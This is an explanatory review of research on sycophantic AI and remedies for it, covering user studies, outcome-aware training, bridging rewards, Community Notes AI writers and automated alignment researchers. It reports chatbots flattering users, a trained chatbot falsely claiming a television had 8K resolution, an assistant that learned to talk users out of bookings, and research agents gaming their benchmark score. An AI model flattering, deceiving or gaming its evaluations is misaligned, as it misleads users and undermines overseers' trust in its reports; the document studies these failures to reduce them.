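*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. The forum had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

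The team also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. After eight exchanges, those with the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the answers 9% higher and were 13% more inclined to return. Optimizing for either ratings or return visits would therefore favor the chatbot that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

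In another of the experiments, people were just as easily swayed whether they believed a reply came from an AI or a person. Reminders that a chatbot isn't human, which California and New York require, therefore seem unlikely to prevent this effect.

The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how flattery compares with a neutral answer. In a longer study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

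People with the flattering chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). They didn't spend significantly less time with others, but they had a weaker preference for advice from friends and family over the chatbot's. The chatbots remembered nothing between conversations, so the study doesn't show what effect an assistant with memory would have.

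Giving users a choice may not help. In a separate test, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood.

The evidence on companion chatbots is less clear. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika, a companion app, or to play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants chatted or played daily for 21 days, and the chatbot had no overall effect on their loneliness or relationships. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot.

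*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with Character.AI's chatbots to lower well-being about a year later. But only 439 of the 1,182 users in the first survey answered the second, and people whose lives were getting worse may have turned to the chatbots more.

### Ratings after the outcome is known

If people regret following bad advice, a developer can wait for the regret before asking for a rating. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a version of this that doesn't require waiting, because a language model simulates the outcome:

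1. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about three products, for instance to find a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the specifications, but the customer can't.
2. The customer buys one of the products or none.
3. The simulation reveals whether the purchase met the customer's requirement.
4. The customer compares this conversation with another one, and training favors the one the customer prefers.

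Ordinary training skips the third step, revealing the outcome. A chatbot trained that way learned to claim falsely that a television had 8K resolution, because the claim pleased customers at the time. Showing customers the outcome removes the benefit of making such false claims.

The researchers then had 200 real people shop with the help of one of the two trained chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
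|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the choice (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test based on immediate ratings would have found the two chatbots about equally good.

This experiment is promising, but shopping is an easy case because a television either has the required resolution or doesn't. Participants who bought nothing received no further information, so their later ratings could not reflect a missed bargain. Personal advice has the same problem, since someone whom a chatbot persuades not to apologize may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. The training also improved a general sycophancy score only slightly, from 0.685 to 0.667, where lower is better.

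A developer could also ask real users to rate an answer again after they have acted on it. In a field study, *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), participants often revised their first ratings when asked again, especially for accuracy and relevance. The study supports collecting delayed ratings but doesn't show that training on them produces a better assistant. As with feed surveys, a developer would have to correct for users who don't respond.

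### Approval from raters who disagree

Reward models usually give each answer a single score. In the standard setup, which *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) takes as its starting point, raters choose between pairs of answers, and the model assumes that

probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. If 70% of raters prefer A, the formula puts A ahead by 0.85 points, and training favors A. The other 30% reduce A's lead, but it makes no difference whether they are scattered individuals or an entire religious group.

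A bridging reward would score each answer separately for each group and use the lowest score, as ranking by diverse approval does for posts. *MaxMin-RLHF* takes its name from this idea of maximizing the minimum. Raters would have to approve or reject each answer individually, since a choice between two answers doesn't show whether a group finds either acceptable.

To get several people to rate the same answer, a developer needs a panel and either invented conversations or real ones that users have agreed to share. A panel has a clear advantage over users' own ratings because, as Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually knows nothing about the individual annotator and so can't tailor its flattery to that person.

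The panel's effect depends on which disagreement it represents. Requiring approval from both left and right could discourage an assistant from echoing a user's politics, but it may not discourage personal flattery, because people on both sides enjoy being told they were right in an argument with a friend. For personal advice, the panel would need people who can see the friend's side. Bridging rewards are a research method, and using them against personal flattery is only an idea.

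### Notes that learn from community ratings

In Community Notes, a diverse crowd already rates the same text. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these ratings to train language models that write notes, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of raters would judge a draft, then estimate the helpfulness score the bridging formula would give it. That estimated score would serve as the reward.

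In the proposal, the researchers also warn that a model might learn to write persuasive but false notes, or settle on a bland, "optimally inoffensive" style. They suggest rewarding original approaches as well, which addresses blandness but not falsehood. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) uses the same name for training on citations, which measure a paper's influence without requiring approval from people who disagree.

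X uses a related system. Its main AI writer relies partly on a version of Grok, the company's language model, that engineers trained on data about which notes people had found helpful. Miller and colleagues report that the system also learns from ratings after it submits a note. Once a note has three ratings, software checks every minute how raters of different viewpoints are responding, and deletes the note if it seems unlikely to succeed. Among notes that people rate, X ends up displaying 29% of those by this AI writer, compared with 17% of those by top human writers. The 29% figure reflects the whole system, so it doesn't show how much Grok's special training contributed.

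An outside experiment suggests that language models can write notes with broad appeal without such a system. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Raters near the political center scored the AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage shrank toward the extremes, especially on the right. In their statistical model, it was about 10 points for a left-leaning rater (viewpoint factor −0.5) and about 1 point for a right-leaning rater (+0.5).

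X nevertheless displayed 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the others. The AI writer could start only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings. Among raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores.

Learning from a community's ratings is a remedy already in use for notes. To apply it to an assistant, a developer would need a similar community to rate sample answers. That seems feasible for common political and factual questions, but much less so for a conversation about someone's marriage.

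### Keeping some users on an older model

Holdout groups are common on feeds and would carry over well to assistants in one respect. Conversations with an assistant are mostly separate, so the holdout group and the other users would influence each other less than they do on a social network.

The comparison is harder to interpret because a new model may flatter people more and also write better code, and users may be happier because of the code. A developer could avoid this problem by training two versions of the new model that differ only in the disputed reward signal, such as thumbs-up ratings, and keeping a small group of users on the version trained without that signal. Running an extra model for months costs money, and withholding a safety improvement from the group would raise the same objection as TikTok's holdout.

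The required group size depends on how large an effect the company wants to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues found a difference of 0.20 standard deviations in social satisfaction, which takes about 390 answers per group to detect with 80% probability. But they compared two deliberately different styles, and an update with a tenth of that effect would require about 39,000. Manipulation aimed at a few susceptible users, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, would barely change the average, so the company would have to survey vulnerable users separately.

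### Training against the failure itself

Developers can also keep the user ratings and add training that counteracts their effects. In one such fix, Williams and colleagues mixed in data from standard safety training, but this reduced harmful behavior only a little, even when the safety data made up 75% of the total. It also improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which made the model look safer than it was.

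They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it only changed the form of the deception. The assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk users out of booking.

AI agents have had more success searching for fixes themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten failures, including sycophancy and deception, in small open models. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and used the result to choose the next method.

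The researchers scored each method on three to five benchmarks to discourage agents from exploiting a single test. For each benchmark, they calculated the fraction of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score that the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method that closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third has an ordinary average of 0.33 but a geometric mean of 0. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

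For all ten failures, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven failures for which experienced researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. The 28 researchers had up to eight hours each but couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' top method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

For sycophancy, nearly all the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In follow-up runs, the complete system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap. The researchers also caught the agents themselves gaming their score in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

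The approach also worked on a much larger model. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 on about 2,400 examples and raised its score on an audit of all ten failures to 65%, close to the released model's 72%.

These experiments were on failures that benchmarks can measure. The sycophancy benchmarks test whether a model gives up a true answer when the user believes a false one, but a question such as whether to apologize to a friend has no reference answer to score against. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements last through extensive further reinforcement learning. The safety-data experiment by Williams and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that they would, because user ratings largely outweighed the safety data even though the model trained on both at once.
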